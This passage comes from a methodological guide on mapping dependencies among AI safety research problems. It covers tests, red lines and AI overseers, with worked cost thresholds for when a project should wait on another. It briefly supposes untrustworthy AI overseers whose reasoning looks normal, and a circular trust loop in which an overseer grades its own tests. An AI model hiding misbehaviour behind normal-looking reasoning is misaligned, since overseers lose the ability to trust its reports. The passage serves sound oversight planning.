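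The definition should also include how widely people will use the system. Critch calculates that people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each operation, on average, to be 55% sure that a million operations will all be safe. Evidence good enough for a small trial may therefore be far too weak for a product with millions of users. This step has failed if two careful readers can disagree about whether a problem is solved.

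The second step is to ask, for each of the 12 ordered pairs, whether anyone could declare the first problem solved while the second remained open. The author should record the result for every pair, including those with no arrow, so that readers know those pairs were checked. If every arrow follows the order in which the problems were first listed, the author may have tested each pair in only one direction.

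The third step is to label each arrow with its kind, the author's confidence in it, and what would count against it. The table does this for six arrows in the example. The arrows and labels are illustrative judgements, not claims by Bengio and colleagues.

| Arrow | Kind | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning → Tests | Helpful input | High | Reading a model's reasoning does not help evaluators predict its failures |
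| Reasoning → Overseers | Helpful input | Medium | Untrustworthy overseers produce reasoning that looks normal |
| Red lines → Tests | Helpful input | Medium | Agreed limits do not change what evaluators measure |
| Tests → Red lines | Deployment dependency | High | Regulators can enforce the limits reliably without testing models |
| Tests → Overseers | Deployment dependency | Medium | Developers can prove from an overseer's design that it is trustworthy |
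| Overseers → Tests | Deployment dependency | Medium | People can grade all the tests themselves |

If the author can't fill in the last column, the arrow is too vague for anyone to correct. If every arrow has the same label, the author may also not have considered how the arrows differ. Forecasts about who will solve a problem should go in a separate column, since Critch and Krueger drew the same arrows but made different forecasts.

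The fourth step is to look for cycles by trying to put the problems in a working order. In the example, Reasoning comes first, but then the procedure stops because Tests forms one cycle with Red lines and another with Overseers. The cycle with Red lines is harmless, since testing can begin with rough limits and only enforcement has to wait for reliable tests.

The cycle with Overseers is more serious because both arrows are deployment dependencies. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. A developer might trust an overseer because it passed the tests, and trust the tests because the overseer graded them. Splitting Tests in two can break the cycle. People grade a small set of tests for the overseer, and the overseer then helps grade a larger set for other models. This step fails if the author removes a cycle by deleting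 the less convenient arrow.

The fifth step is to look for shared prerequisites. Red lines and Overseers both rely on Tests, so weak tests could undermine both. A funder might support more than one approach to testing in case one fails. If many problems rely on one result and nobody is responsible for producing it, the author should point out that gap prominently.

The last step is to date the graph and choose someone to update it. CSET's map of research changed while Toner and Acharya were preparing their paper, so they listed the closest new match for each of their original clusters. Bengio and colleagues explain what has changed since their 2025 edition.

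Staff changes can also make an agenda out of date. In June 2026, about a year after UK AISI's alignment team published its agenda, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the team had helped found a new nonprofit, Sequent. If a graph still shows a solved problem as an obstacle, nobody is keeping it up to date.

### The cost of a false arrow

A false arrow can do more damage than a missing one if it leads people to put off work they could start now. Critch recalls AI researchers saying that it was "too soon to think about" alignment, and finds that many alignment researchers now take the same view of problems involving many people and many AI systems. Both groups treated earlier progress as a strict prerequisite when it may only have been helpful.

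Delays in research can also delay regulation. Critch argues that governments rarely require something that seems technically impossible. Companies can more easily dismiss a demand for a safety method as unrealistic if the method is ten years from discovery than if it is one year away. A false arrow that delayed research on sharing control of AI systems could therefore also delay rules that require shared control.

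A funder can estimate how confident to be before making one project wait for another. Suppose that waiting needlessly would cost $8 million in lost benefits, while starting too early would waste $2 million. Let *p* be the probability that the arrow is a real strict prerequisite. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

- Waiting: 8 × (1 − *p*)
- Starting now: 2 × *p*

Waiting is better only if *p* is greater than 80%. Early work is rarely a complete waste, so the real threshold may be higher.

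Deployment dependencies can reverse this result. Suppose that delaying a release needlessly would again cost $8 million, but releasing too early would cause $800 million of damage. Waiting then costs less on average if the chance that the dependency is real exceeds about 1% (8/808). An author should therefore require strong evidence before telling researchers to wait, but can justify delaying the release of a dangerous system on much weaker evidence.
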